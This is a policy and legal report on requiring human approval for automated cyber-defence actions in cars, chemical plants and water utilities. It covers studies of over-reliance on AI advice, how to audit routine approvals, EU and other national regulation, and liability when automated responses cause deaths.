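Harms that the designers did not foresee are the hardest to prevent. The designers of the car system REACT left out injuries caused by its own responses, and responding faster would not correct that. Supervisors can add the missing rule after an accident, but that doesn't help the first person hurt. Someone on site may know about a danger that the software cannot detect, such as a maintenance crew working inside a vessel that day.

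### The case for approving irreversible actions

Approval therefore makes most sense for actions that nobody can undo, because a review afterwards comes too late.

*Checkmate, cyber security?* (Bosch, Fransen and colleagues, 2023), a position paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, argues that operators should be able to intervene, probably at every stage. It proposes adjustable autonomy, in which people can raise or lower the software's freedom to act, and suggests that false alarms should be close to zero before anyone removes people from the process. That condition is too strict for blocking one connection but reasonable for a shutdown. In the earlier false-alarm table, even a detector that made one error in ten million checks would be wrong in about 10% of its alarms.

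The software cannot always detect when a human should take over. Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025) summarises a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy regulator. It lists as a myth the belief that automated systems reliably hand over control in unusual situations, because most cannot accurately assess their own limits. An owner should therefore require human approval for particular actions, as in the list of permissions in the previous section, rather than rely on the software to identify when approval is needed.

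The main objection to requiring human approval is that waiting for it can also cause deaths. Approval is therefore safe only if something else, such as a mechanical relief valve or automatic isolation, limits the harm in the meantime.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief raises a different objection, that reviewers under pressure may simply approve whatever they see. The human check then adds delay without protection. The author still sees value in reviewers who catch obvious errors and wants rules that separate reversible actions from irreversible ones.

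### Experiments on following automated advice

People who rely too much on software make two kinds of error, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains. They follow bad advice, or they miss a problem because the software did not flag it. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested both on 167 professional security analysts. Each analyst judged whether 25 emails were malicious. One group saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons, and a control group worked without them. (A third group received the emails in the AI's order of priority but did not know about the AI.)

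The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two in each analyst's queue. He changed the verdict on one malicious email to harmless and on one harmless email to malicious, each with a plausible explanation.

| Email and AI verdict | Analyst's judgement | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Malicious, wrongly marked harmless | Harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, wrongly marked malicious | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
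| Malicious, correctly marked | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly marked | Harmless | 86% | 65% |

A wrong "harmless" verdict made analysts nearly three times as likely to miss a threat. A wrong "malicious" verdict made no clear difference, and Bono concludes that analysts were not simply approving those verdicts. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent. The advice also helped analysts recognise harmless emails, so withholding it would have caused other mistakes. Analysts were told that "harmless" verdicts were 95% correct, so some deference was reasonable. The result is still worrying for a plant, because people checked least carefully when the software found nothing wrong.

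The field study by Banstola and colleagues gives a more favourable picture. Six experienced analysts chose to use an AI assistant on 108 real alerts in 2026. The assistant could look up information but not change anything. The analysts used some or all of its text in 91% of their reports but kept its verdict in only 67%. They kept its recommendation in 69% and removed the recommended action in the other 34 reports.

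Many of these disagreements came from the analysts' local knowledge. The assistant called 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those concerned the same type of encrypted connection, which looks suspicious in general but is ordinary on a network full of students. One analyst also asked the assistant where a suspicious web address had come from and found that the assistant had invented it.

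Nobody independently checked the analysts' decisions, so the study does not show that they were right. The analysts never added a stronger action than the assistant had recommended, so they may have been better at stopping needless responses than at noticing missed attacks. They also chose which alerts to give the assistant.

Training and experience may reduce over-reliance on AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy West Point had an estimated 8.3% chance of following wrong AI advice on easy tasks, compared with 18.2% for the general public, though the cadets may also have differed from the public in other ways. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found over-reliance and four that did not. The evidence of over-reliance was much weaker for experts doing their usual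 work, so results from online volunteers may overstate the risk for trained operators.

The effect of a three-minute limit is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, notes that earlier findings on time pressure conflict and that its effect may depend on the task. The effort required to correct the AI seems to matter more consistently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

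### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them improved results when people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better.

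The newer *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated review that adds studies as they appear, covers 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination beats about 70% of people working alone but only about 36% of results from the better of people alone and AI alone.

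A human check is therefore most likely to help where people know something the software doesn't, such as who is in a building, and likely to do harm where the software is much better at a task, such as spotting a pattern in thousands of network messages. Owners should be careful with average accuracy, though, because it counts a missed attack that kills someone the same as any other error. A check that slightly lowers the average could still be worth having if it prevents a rare disaster.

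Bono's results can illustrate this at the invented chemical plant, although emails are a poor substitute for process alarms. The plant has 10.5 false alarms and one real attack a year. The software isolates the network automatically, which leaves 0.005 expected deaths from the attack unless the plant also shuts down. Suppose the supervisor refuses 46% of shutdown requests based on false alarms and 12% of those based on real attacks, the rates at which Bono's analysts rejected incorrect and correct "malicious" verdicts.

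| Yearly effect of requiring approval | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Needless shutdowns avoided | 4.8 |
| Deaths prevented by avoiding them | 0.00048 |
| Deaths caused by refusing a needed shutdown | 0.0006 |

The human check has almost no effect on the number of deaths and saves the owner almost £1m. If the software did not isolate the network first, wrong refusals would cause 0.0024 deaths, five times as many as the check prevents. A supervisor who refused 80% of the needless shutdowns would prevent 0.00084 deaths, so the check would save lives as well as money with isolation in place. These figures exclude deaths that occur while the software waits for an answer.

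### What a working check needs

Law can require human oversight, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems, but the system's owner has to make it work. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls for operators who can override the system, understand its decisions and act without fear of repercussions, according to Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025). These recommendations mainly concern decisions about individuals, but they also suit decisions about machinery.

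Supervisors need enough time to do the check. The owner should measure how long it takes in drills, including one at night when the first person called does not answer. Supervisors also need evidence that does not come from the system under attack, such as the reading from a mechanical gauge. *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, likewise calls for operators to have an accurate and current view of events and the power to redirect or terminate the system.

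Evidence should be quick to verify. Banstola's analysts hardly used the AI assistant until it attached screenshots of its sources, which saved them from repeating each search. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem. A short explanation beside a live gauge reading is therefore better than a long, persuasive one.

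A supervisor's authority depends on how the system's owner treats mistakes. If the owner disciplines supervisors for needless £200,000 shutdowns but never for refusing a necessary one, supervisors will learn to refuse. The owner should promise in writing to judge each decision by what the supervisor knew at the time. The supervisor must also be able to order a shutdown without first finding a senior manager to approve it.

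Training should include wrong advice from the software in both directions, because people who have only seen it succeed have no reason to doubt it. Making people record their own judgement before they see the software's recommendation reduces over-reliance. This takes time, so it suits a water utility with an hour to decide better than a plant with three minutes. Approving and refusing should take the same number of clicks, since people correct fewer errors when correcting them takes more work.

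A human check also needs the safe default described in the previous section, in case nobody answers. EDPS (2026) advises more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high. In a fleet, the default has to work even when thousands of cars are waiting at once, so it cannot require them to queue for remote staff.

### How an auditor can spot routine approval

An approval button and a signed log do not prove that anyone checked anything. The Cipher Brief article cites Microsoft's "digital escort" programme, under which American staff made changes to government cloud systems for engineers in China. The escorts had less technical skill than the engineers and often did not understand the changes, but a log of their work would still have shown that a person made each one.

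The auditor can start by comparing how often supervisors refuse requests with how often the software is wrong. A high approval rate is suspicious only when the software makes many mistakes. If only 9% of the plant's alarms are real, a supervisor who approves all 11 shutdown requests in a year is almost certainly not checking them. But if the software were right 98% of the time, a careful supervisor would approve about 98% of requests. Frequent refusals do not prove good judgement, because the supervisor may be refusing the wrong requests.

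Timing is often more revealing. If an engineer needs two minutes to read the evidence and the supervisor usually approves within eight seconds, the supervisor is probably not checking it properly. The auditor should also look for batch approvals, identical written reasons, evidence files that nobody opened, and fewer refusals towards the end of a shift. None of these signs is conclusive. For example, an experienced operator may recognise a familiar false alarm almost at once.

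Recording how often people change their minds is also useful. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) automatically logged each time a participant changed an initial judgement after reading the AI's explanation. An auditor could do the same wherever supervisors record their own view before seeing the software's answer. If supervisors nearly always switch to that answer, their second decision adds little. The auditor still has to know which answers were right, since good advice should change people's minds.

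Planting errors, as Bono did, solves that problem. The auditor inserts false alarms and wrong "all clear" reports, and the system intercepts the supervisor's decision so that it doesn't affect the real equipment. Staff should know that tests happen but not when. If supervisors catch 16 of 20 planted errors, their true success rate is probably between 56% and 94%, so a few tests are not enough to tell a good check from a mediocre one.

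A busy fleet can mix 20 tests into its normal alarms over a few weeks. At the chemical plant, 20 tests a year would outnumber the real alarms, and supervisors might start to assume that every alarm was a test. The plant should run most of its tests in a simulator and keep unannounced ones rare.

If supervisors still miss most planted errors after more training and better information, the owner should treat the action as automatic, even if the procedure requires a human check. If the owner would not allow the software to take that action alone, it has to narrow the action, install another physical safeguard or withdraw the permission.

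## What law and regulation require before the system is used

Human checks take staff, training and time, so it matters whether the law requires them. As of December 2026, the main laws in the EU, Britain, the United States and South Korea do not appear to require a person to approve each action of a cyber-defence system. None of them puts a price on a risk to life. The EU AI Act goes furthest on human oversight, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, and they may never cover some defence software.

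### Two routes into the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Cyber-defence software can enter that class as part of critical infrastructure or of a regulated product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, set out how the Commission interprets both routes.

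The infrastructure route covers AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but not chemical plants. The Commission says the owner must also be an organisation that its government has designated as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that the same software falls outside the rules if an undesignated owner uses it. A city's water company may therefore be covered when a small town's is not, even though the small town is more likely to lack an independent safeguard.

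The product route covers AI that is a product under one of the EU's listed safety laws, or a safety component of one, if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The listed laws include those on machinery, pressure equipment and vehicles. An owner can't avoid this route by buying the software separately, because the European Commission treats updates, add-ons and remote services as covered.

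Neither set of duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the infrastructure duties to 2 December 2027 and the product duties to 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). These dates are fixed, whether or not the supporting technical standards are ready.

Systems already in service before those dates stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly. McCann FitzGerald notes that systems used by public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A private water company could therefore install defence software in November 2027 and have none of these duties for years. The company's position is less clear if it later lets the software stop the pumps, or if the software keeps learning. Letting the software stop the pumps looks like a significant change, but a routine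 update to the detector probably isn't one.

### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the supervisor must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, guard against trusting it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. The supervisor must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar control. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

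These duties put a human on the loop. The Act requires confirmation before action only in remote biometric identification, where in most cases two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for infrastructure, which suggests that its drafters did not intend supervisors to approve every response there.

Switching off cyber-defence software can leave the plant in danger, so an owner should ask the vendor whether the stop button protects the plant or only the software.

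Article 9, the relevant provision on weighing life against money, requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible and to make sure that the remaining risk is "acceptable". The first requirement does not mention cost and seems to give life strict priority, but the second allows almost any rule. Providers of infrastructure systems also check their own compliance, without an outside assessor. The provider could therefore decide what is acceptable, although it knows little about the site.

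### Recital 55 and software that can stop the pumps

Recital 55 of the EU's AI Act, part of the opening text that explains the regulation's purpose, states that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components of critical infrastructure. On a quick reading, this seems to exempt all the defence software in a waterworks.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) adopts the exclusion. Its examples of excluded software include a decoy system that identifies and neutralises threats in real time, so software does not become high-risk just because it acts automatically. In McCann FitzGerald's summary, for example, AI that looks for anomalies in electricity grid data to monitor load, stability or shutdown procedures is high-risk, but AI that monitors the grid's networks for cyber-attacks is not.

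The same draft lists AI as a safety component if it triggers a safe stop in a dangerous condition. Defence software that stops the pumps because an intruder is poisoning the water fits that description, but it also fits the exclusion if the vendor calls it a cybersecurity product.

Two other passages could help a vendor who wants to stay outside. The draft excludes components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties, and a hacker is a third party. The passage mentions online intermediaries, though, so the Commission may not have had hackers in mind. Under the draft, assessors should also consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm anyway. This is sensible, because software at a pumping station with a mechanical cut-off is less critical to safety than the same software at a station without one.

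Recitals help courts to interpret a law but have no binding force. In *Nilsson* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that nobody can rely on recitals to depart from a law's provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), it added that nobody can use them to interpret a provision in a way clearly contrary to its wording. Article 3(14) of the AI Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunctioning endangers people or property. Software that can wrongly cut off a city's water meets the second half of that definition whatever its purpose. Legislators amended the definition in July 2026, adding a sentence to explain what a safety function is, but they did not exclude cybersecurity, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

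A vendor could answer that the recital does not contradict the article but explains how it applies to infrastructure, which is a normal use of a recital. That argument is fairly strong for software that only watches a network. It is much weaker for software that controls pumps, because the recital excludes only components used "solely" for cybersecurity. The most plausible reading is that the software's powers decide the matter. For a designated water company, that would give roughly these results:

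| What the software may do | Likely position from December 2027 |
|---|---|
| Warn staff about a suspicious login | Outside the high-risk rules |
| Block an unknown computer | Probably outside, unless the block could stop the pumps |
| Hold the disinfectant dose steady to prevent poisoning | Probably high-risk |
| Stop the pumps to keep bad water out of the mains | Probably high-risk |

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) does not settle the point, because it states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines were also still a draft in September 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. It could be years before a court rules on the question.

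The vendor has considerable control over whether the high-risk rules apply, because the system's intended purpose depends on the vendor's instructions, technical documents and sales material. A vendor that wants to avoid the duties can describe a pump-stopping product as network security. The owner can still demand the protection by contract and, according to the draft, a critical company may require compliance with the high-risk rules when it buys software without revealing that it has been designated as critical.

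### Why the answer changes for a chemical plant

The Commission reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for products. Under its draft, the cybersecurity exclusion applies only to critical infrastructure, and a cybersecurity component of a product can be a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports that another Commission document, on radio equipment, also treated AI cybersecurity components as high-risk.

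The product draft is also more realistic about how defence software fails, because it counts false positives, delays and gradual loss of accuracy as failures. Software can therefore qualify as a safety component if a shutdown triggered by a false alarm would put people or property in danger. The danger has to be more than theoretical, and purely financial loss does not count. A false alarm that only makes the owner lose some sales would not make the software a safety component, but one that ruins a batch of goods might.

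Two of the draft's examples resemble the chemical plant case: AI that monitors gas concentrations and commands a shutdown, and AI that predicts a runaway rise in pressure and triggers protective measures. Defence software that shuts down a reactor after detecting an intruder does much the same thing for a different reason.

It is still uncertain whether such software would be high-risk, because it would have to be part of a regulated product. If an owner installs a tool on the plant's network ten years after buying the pressure vessel, the tool may not legally be part of the vessel. The case for treating the software as high-risk is stronger if the vessel's manufacturer supplies it or approves its connection to the safety equipment.

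Oddly, a tool that monitors the network and can cause a dangerous failure might be classed as high-risk in a pressure system but exempt in a waterworks, where it could harm far more people.

### Security duties on owners and vendors

Other EU laws apply whether or not the software is high-risk. NIS2, the directive on cybersecurity in important sectors, covers water suppliers and many chemical manufacturers and carmakers. Governments had until 17 October 2024 to write it into national law. Owners must manage their cyber risks with measures appropriate to the danger. They must consider how severely an incident would affect society and the economy, not only their own losses. They may also consider the cost of the measures, but the directive sets no threshold for when a measure costs too much.

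Under NIS2, an organisation's management body must approve its security measures, oversee them and take training. Its members can be held liable for breaches of the rules. Allowing software to stop a process without human approval is in effect a security measure, so the decision should go to the board and not just the security team.

Some countries are late, including France, where the National Assembly did not pass its version until 17 November 2026. The vote was 464 to 64, and the text still had to go to a joint committee with the Senate, according to ChannelNews' *L'Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026). The bill would allow fines of up to €10m or 2% of worldwide turnover for the most important organisations. It would also write the directive on critical entities into French law. Until that law is in force, it may be hard to tell which French water companies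 meet the Commission's condition for the infrastructure route.

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates hardware and software products with a digital connection. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited weaknesses since 11 September 2026, and the remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Act puts intrusion detection and prevention systems in a class that normally needs an outside assessment, and many cyber-defence products probably fall into that class. It also requires products to minimise their harmful effects on services that other devices provide. This requirement is the closest any of these laws comes to a rule against provoked shutdowns, but it concerns the availability of services, so an assessor could apply it without asking whether anyone would get hurt.

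From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires machine builders to design control systems that withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. Emergency stops must work in every operating mode, so defence software must never be able to block one. The Digital Omnibus also amended this regulation, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Commission wrote its draft guidelines two months earlier, so machine builders should check the draft's passages on machinery against the amended law.

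### Vehicle rules

UN Regulation 155 has applied to new types of vehicle in the EU since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. To sell a car, the manufacturer must show an approval authority that it manages cyber risks throughout the vehicle's life. It must take measures to detect and prevent attacks, monitor its vehicles on the road, and respond to new threats within a reasonable time. The regulation does not specify the response, so a car could comply whether it isolates its own driver-assistance computer at 110 km/h or only sends a report to the manufacturer.

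Manufacturers often use ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard, to show that they meet the regulation. The standard does not specify how ratings for safety and financial harm relate, so an approval authority could accept a car whose software counts bankruptcy and death equally.

The AI Act adds little to this for now. The Commission gives lane assistance as an example of AI that can be a safety component of a vehicle, but only a few of the Act's articles apply to vehicles. In the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, these are Articles 6(1), 60a and 102 to 112, which leaves out Article 14 on human oversight. The later articles require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, so those rules may require human oversight.

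Germany's Road Traffic Act requires driverless cars to have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the driving function and must assess and approve certain manoeuvres that the car proposes when it cannot continue by itself. The rule deals with driving problems, not cyber-attacks. Such approval suits a car that has already stopped, as in the Cruise accident, but is too slow for one with four seconds to respond.

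### Industrial standards on security and safety

Engineers have dealt with conflicts between security and safety more directly than legislators have. IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, protects "essential functions", meaning those needed to protect health, safety and the environment and to keep the equipment available. Security measures must not harm these functions unless a risk assessment supports it. The functions must also continue when the network's boundary protection cuts the plant off from outside.

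That last requirement applies when defence software isolates a control network. An owner who follows the standard would have to show that the cooling keeps running after isolation before allowing the software to isolate the network. The series also calls for separating safety equipment from the rest of the network, which supports the earlier advice to keep defence software away from the safety controllers.

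The exception for measures that a risk assessment supports is wide, though. The definition of essential functions also includes both health and availability but doesn't rank them. When the software can protect people only by stopping production, two essential functions conflict, and the standard leaves the choice to whoever writes the assessment.

IEC 61508, the basic standard for electronic safety systems, sets four levels of reliability. For equipment that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, a level 2 function may fail between once in 100 and once in 1,000 demands, and a level 3 function between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000. The 2010 edition calls for engineers to analyse security threats if malicious action is reasonably foreseeable. It also advises against using AI to correct faults at level 2 and above.

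A learning agent such as the one KTH tested would therefore be hard to qualify as a safety system. By the rule of thumb given earlier, proving that it reached level 3 would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. This gives owners another reason to leave the last line of defence to a conventional safety system.

The standard does not set a limit on tolerable risk. National law or the owner has to set that limit before engineers can choose a level. Neither standard is law in itself, but regulators and customers often treat them as evidence of good practice, and a contract can make them binding.

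### Britain, the United States and South Korea

Britain has no equivalent of the EU AI Act. Its Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services, including large water suppliers, to take appropriate and proportionate security measures. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced on 12 November 2025, would extend these regulations to medium and large firms that manage other organisations' IT, as Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* (2026) explains. The bill would also let regulators designate critical suppliers. Either change could cover a vendor that runs a water company's defence software remotely, which matters because one bad update could affect all the vendor's customers at once.

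The Bill was at its report stage in the House of Lords in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. In October, the government proposed an amendment on learning from AI security incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. A week earlier, it had said it would look at near-miss reporting and at incidents involving autonomous agents, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Near-miss reports would be useful for defence software because owners need to know about needless shutdowns that hurt nobody to estimate the danger of the next one.

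The Bill was still before Parliament in mid-November. Eight days before a major vote due on 24 November, a Lords committee complained that the Bill fell short of the security standards the country needed (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). After a Bill like this passes, much of the detail comes later in secondary legislation.

British safety law is older and does more to settle how to balance life against money. The duty to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, which includes the gross disproportion test, applies to cyber-defence software just as it does to a machine guard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which self-driving cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This sets a minimum for the car as a whole but doesn't help an engineer choose between two responses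 to an attack.

The United States has no general federal law on human oversight of AI, and its safety rules differ by sector. A 2018 law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and prepare emergency plans. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cybersecurity to routine inspections of water systems, then withdrew the plan after states and water associations challenged it in court. Workplace safety rules from 1992 require chemical plants that handle large quantities of dangerous substances to review hazards before they change a process. Connecting software that can shut down a reactor would probably count as such a change. Carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, and the federal advice on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary.

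South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It regulates "high-impact" AI, which could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights, in areas including energy supply, drinking-water production and the operation of transport. Businesses that develop such AI or offer services based on it must have a risk-management plan and provide for human supervision. The Act has no exclusion like the one in Recital 55. A vendor in Korea may therefore already have a duty that a European vendor will not have until December 2027 at the earliest, though the Korean government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. Under both the Korean and European Acts, supervision does not mean approving each action.

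### The car, the plant and the city's water

| | Main EU rules | Does the law demand a human check? | Does it set the balance between life and money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | UN Regulation 155, general vehicle safety law | Not for a cyber response. Germany requires a technical supervisor for driverless cars | No, apart from Germany's priority for life in driverless cars |
| Chemical plant | NIS2, product safety laws, perhaps the AI Act from August 2028 | Only a power to oversee and stop, if the software is high-risk | No. Britain applies the gross disproportion test |
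| City water | NIS2, and the AI Act from December 2027 if the owner is designated and the software has a safety role | Only a power to oversee and stop, if the software is high-risk | No |

The manufacturer must satisfy an approval authority before it can sell the car. In the motorway example, the authority would ask whether the manufacturer had identified the attack and reduced the risk. It might not ask whether isolating the driver-assistance computer could kill someone, although general vehicle safety rules might prompt the question. If nobody asked, REACT could pass the cybersecurity part of the review even though it has no term for injuries caused by its own responses.

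The EU's Seveso III Directive on major accidents also applies to the chemical plant if the site holds enough dangerous material. It requires the operator to take "all necessary measures" to prevent major accidents, but does not specify whether shutdowns costing £2.3m a year count as necessary. If the plant were in Britain, the gross disproportion test would give a more definite answer, as calculated earlier, but only after the owner had chosen a factor.

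The water company is the most likely of the three to owe the duties in Article 14. Whether it does depends on whether the government has designated it, when it installed the software and how the vendor describes the product, none of which has much to do with danger. If it counts as a public authority, it must comply by August 2030 even with an old system. A company that can't tell whether Article 14 applies to it would do well to buy software that meets the requirements anyway, because the stop button, the training and the power to reverse a response cost much less at the start than when added to a working system. The company will still have to decide whether the software may stop the pumps without human approval.

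## Who answers for an automated decision that causes harm

An owner can meet every requirement and still face a claim if somebody dies. A court then has to divide responsibility for an action the software took in seconds among people who each made a small decision about the system, often months apart.

Suppose a city water company in the EU puts defence software into service in January 2027. One night in March, a contractor's laptop connects to the pump network for the first time in three months. There is no attack, but the software puts the chance of one at 90% and warns that it will stop a pumping station in two minutes unless somebody cancels. The supervisor is dealing with another alarm and doesn't cancel, so the station stops. Restarting it takes six hours. A nearby hospital has a reserve tank that should last eight hours, but it is half full and runs dry after four. The hospital can't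 run its dialysis machines, and a patient dies.

| Party | What it decided | What it could be liable for |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | To leave harm from a lost water supply out of the score | Compensation without proof of fault, or negligence |
| Integrator, which connected the software to the pumps | To reuse an old customer list that omitted the hospital | Negligence, and breach of its contract with the owner |
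| Owner | To accept the settings and allow a shutdown without approval | Negligence, regulatory fines, prosecution |
| Supervisor | To deal with the other alarm first | Discipline, or prosecution for extreme carelessness |
| Public authority | To accept the owner's plan without asking who used the station | Usually little, depending on national law |

The hospital might also be liable, because it let its tank run down.

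### Claims that don't require proof of fault

The family's easiest route to compensation is probably the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It makes manufacturers pay when a defect in their product causes death, injury or some kinds of property damage, even if they took care. Software now counts as a product. The rules apply only to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, so if the water company had installed the software a few months earlier, the family would have had to use older law.

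A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of connecting it to other products. A vendor should foresee that hospitals use water, so a score that leaves out hospitals looks like a defect.

The family has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. If the family's claim is plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the vendor fails to do so. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the family shows that it is likely. The vendor can try to rebut these presumptions.

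The integrator would count as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the software outside the vendor's control. Unless product safety law sets its own test, a change is substantial only if it adds to the danger and the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee it. A vendor that invites customers to adjust the weights has foreseen such changes and probably stays liable. An owner that writes its own defence software is a manufacturer too.

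The vendor can't reduce what it owes the family by blaming the hospital's half-empty tank, and no contract can limit the family's claim. The vendor has a defence if the defect resulted from complying with the law, so if a regulation had required the software to stop the pumps, the family might have to pursue the state instead. In this case, the authority only accepted the owner's plan and did not require the shutdown.

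The family's rights also depend on national law, which each country had to pass by 9 December 2026. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished by early November and reports no significant progress in 13 countries, but it missed the German act. Austria had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

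If a country is late in putting the Directive into national law, the family normally can't rely on the Directive itself against a private vendor. Judges there must still interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can, and the family might be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

### Negligence and the English position

The same death would be a harder case in England. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges backed by the Ministry of Justice, thinks the Act's strict liability covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, according to Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Final Legal Statement On Liability For AI Harms*. A family might have a claim under the Act if the software came inside a box fitted at the pumping station, but not if the water company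 downloaded it.

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed in October 2026 to extend strict liability to standalone software and AI, as The Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) explains. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, according to Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026). Northern Ireland must adopt the EU rules but had reported little progress by September.

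Until then, an English family would usually have to prove negligence, which means showing that somebody owed the patient a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused the death. The taskforce thinks the ordinary "but for" test will generally work for AI. If doctors agreed the patient had only a 40% chance of surviving even with dialysis, the claim would fail, because English courts require survival to have been more likely than not.

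The software is not a legal person, so nobody can be liable for its conduct in the way an employer is liable for an employee's. The water company is still liable for a supervisor's carelessness and for its own choice to allow the shutdown. According to Mondaq's *AI Liability*, a vendor may also take on a duty of care by continuing to supply updates.

Negligence is also the fallback in the EU, for instance in a claim against an owner who did not make the software. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to revive such rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

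### If the software holds back

Now suppose the attack is real. The intruder has taken over the company's own control computer, which the software may not block, so the software can only stop the pumps or do nothing. It scores a poisoning at 100 points and used to score a stopped station at 20, so it would stop the pumps when the chance of an attack passed 20%. After complaints about needless shutdowns, the owner raised the station's score to 40, which raised the threshold to 40%. The software estimates the chance of an attack at 30% and leaves the pumps running. The attacker raises the dose of a treatment chemical, and a resident dies.

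The vendor's position is worse in one respect, because the Directive requires courts to consider a product's failure to prevent damage when that is its purpose. Nor can the vendor reduce its liability because a criminal contributed to the death. But a single failure does not prove a defect, since no defence stops every attack, and this system would have acted under the earlier setting.

The owner is therefore the more obvious party to sue. English courts are more willing to hold people liable for making things worse than for failing to help. In a 1997 case, *Capital & Counties v Hampshire*, a fire brigade was liable because its officer turned off a building's sprinklers, but the court also held that brigades generally have no duty to answer a call. Stopping a hospital's water resembles turning off the sprinklers. Leaving an attacker in control looks more like failing to help, but a water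 company can't easily rely on that argument, because it supplies the water that people drink. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator who had agreed to lock a house but left it open had to pay for what a thief stole.

American judges sometimes express negligence as a formula, which Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A person is careless if:

Cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

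Suppose there is a 30% chance of a real attack, which would have a 1-in-100 chance of killing someone. At the US government's value of $14.2m per death, the expected loss is $42,600. If stopping the station would have cost $30,000, including any risk to hospital patients, failing to stop it was careless. Software that uses weights does almost the same calculation, so an expert witness could check whether the owner's figures met the legal standard.

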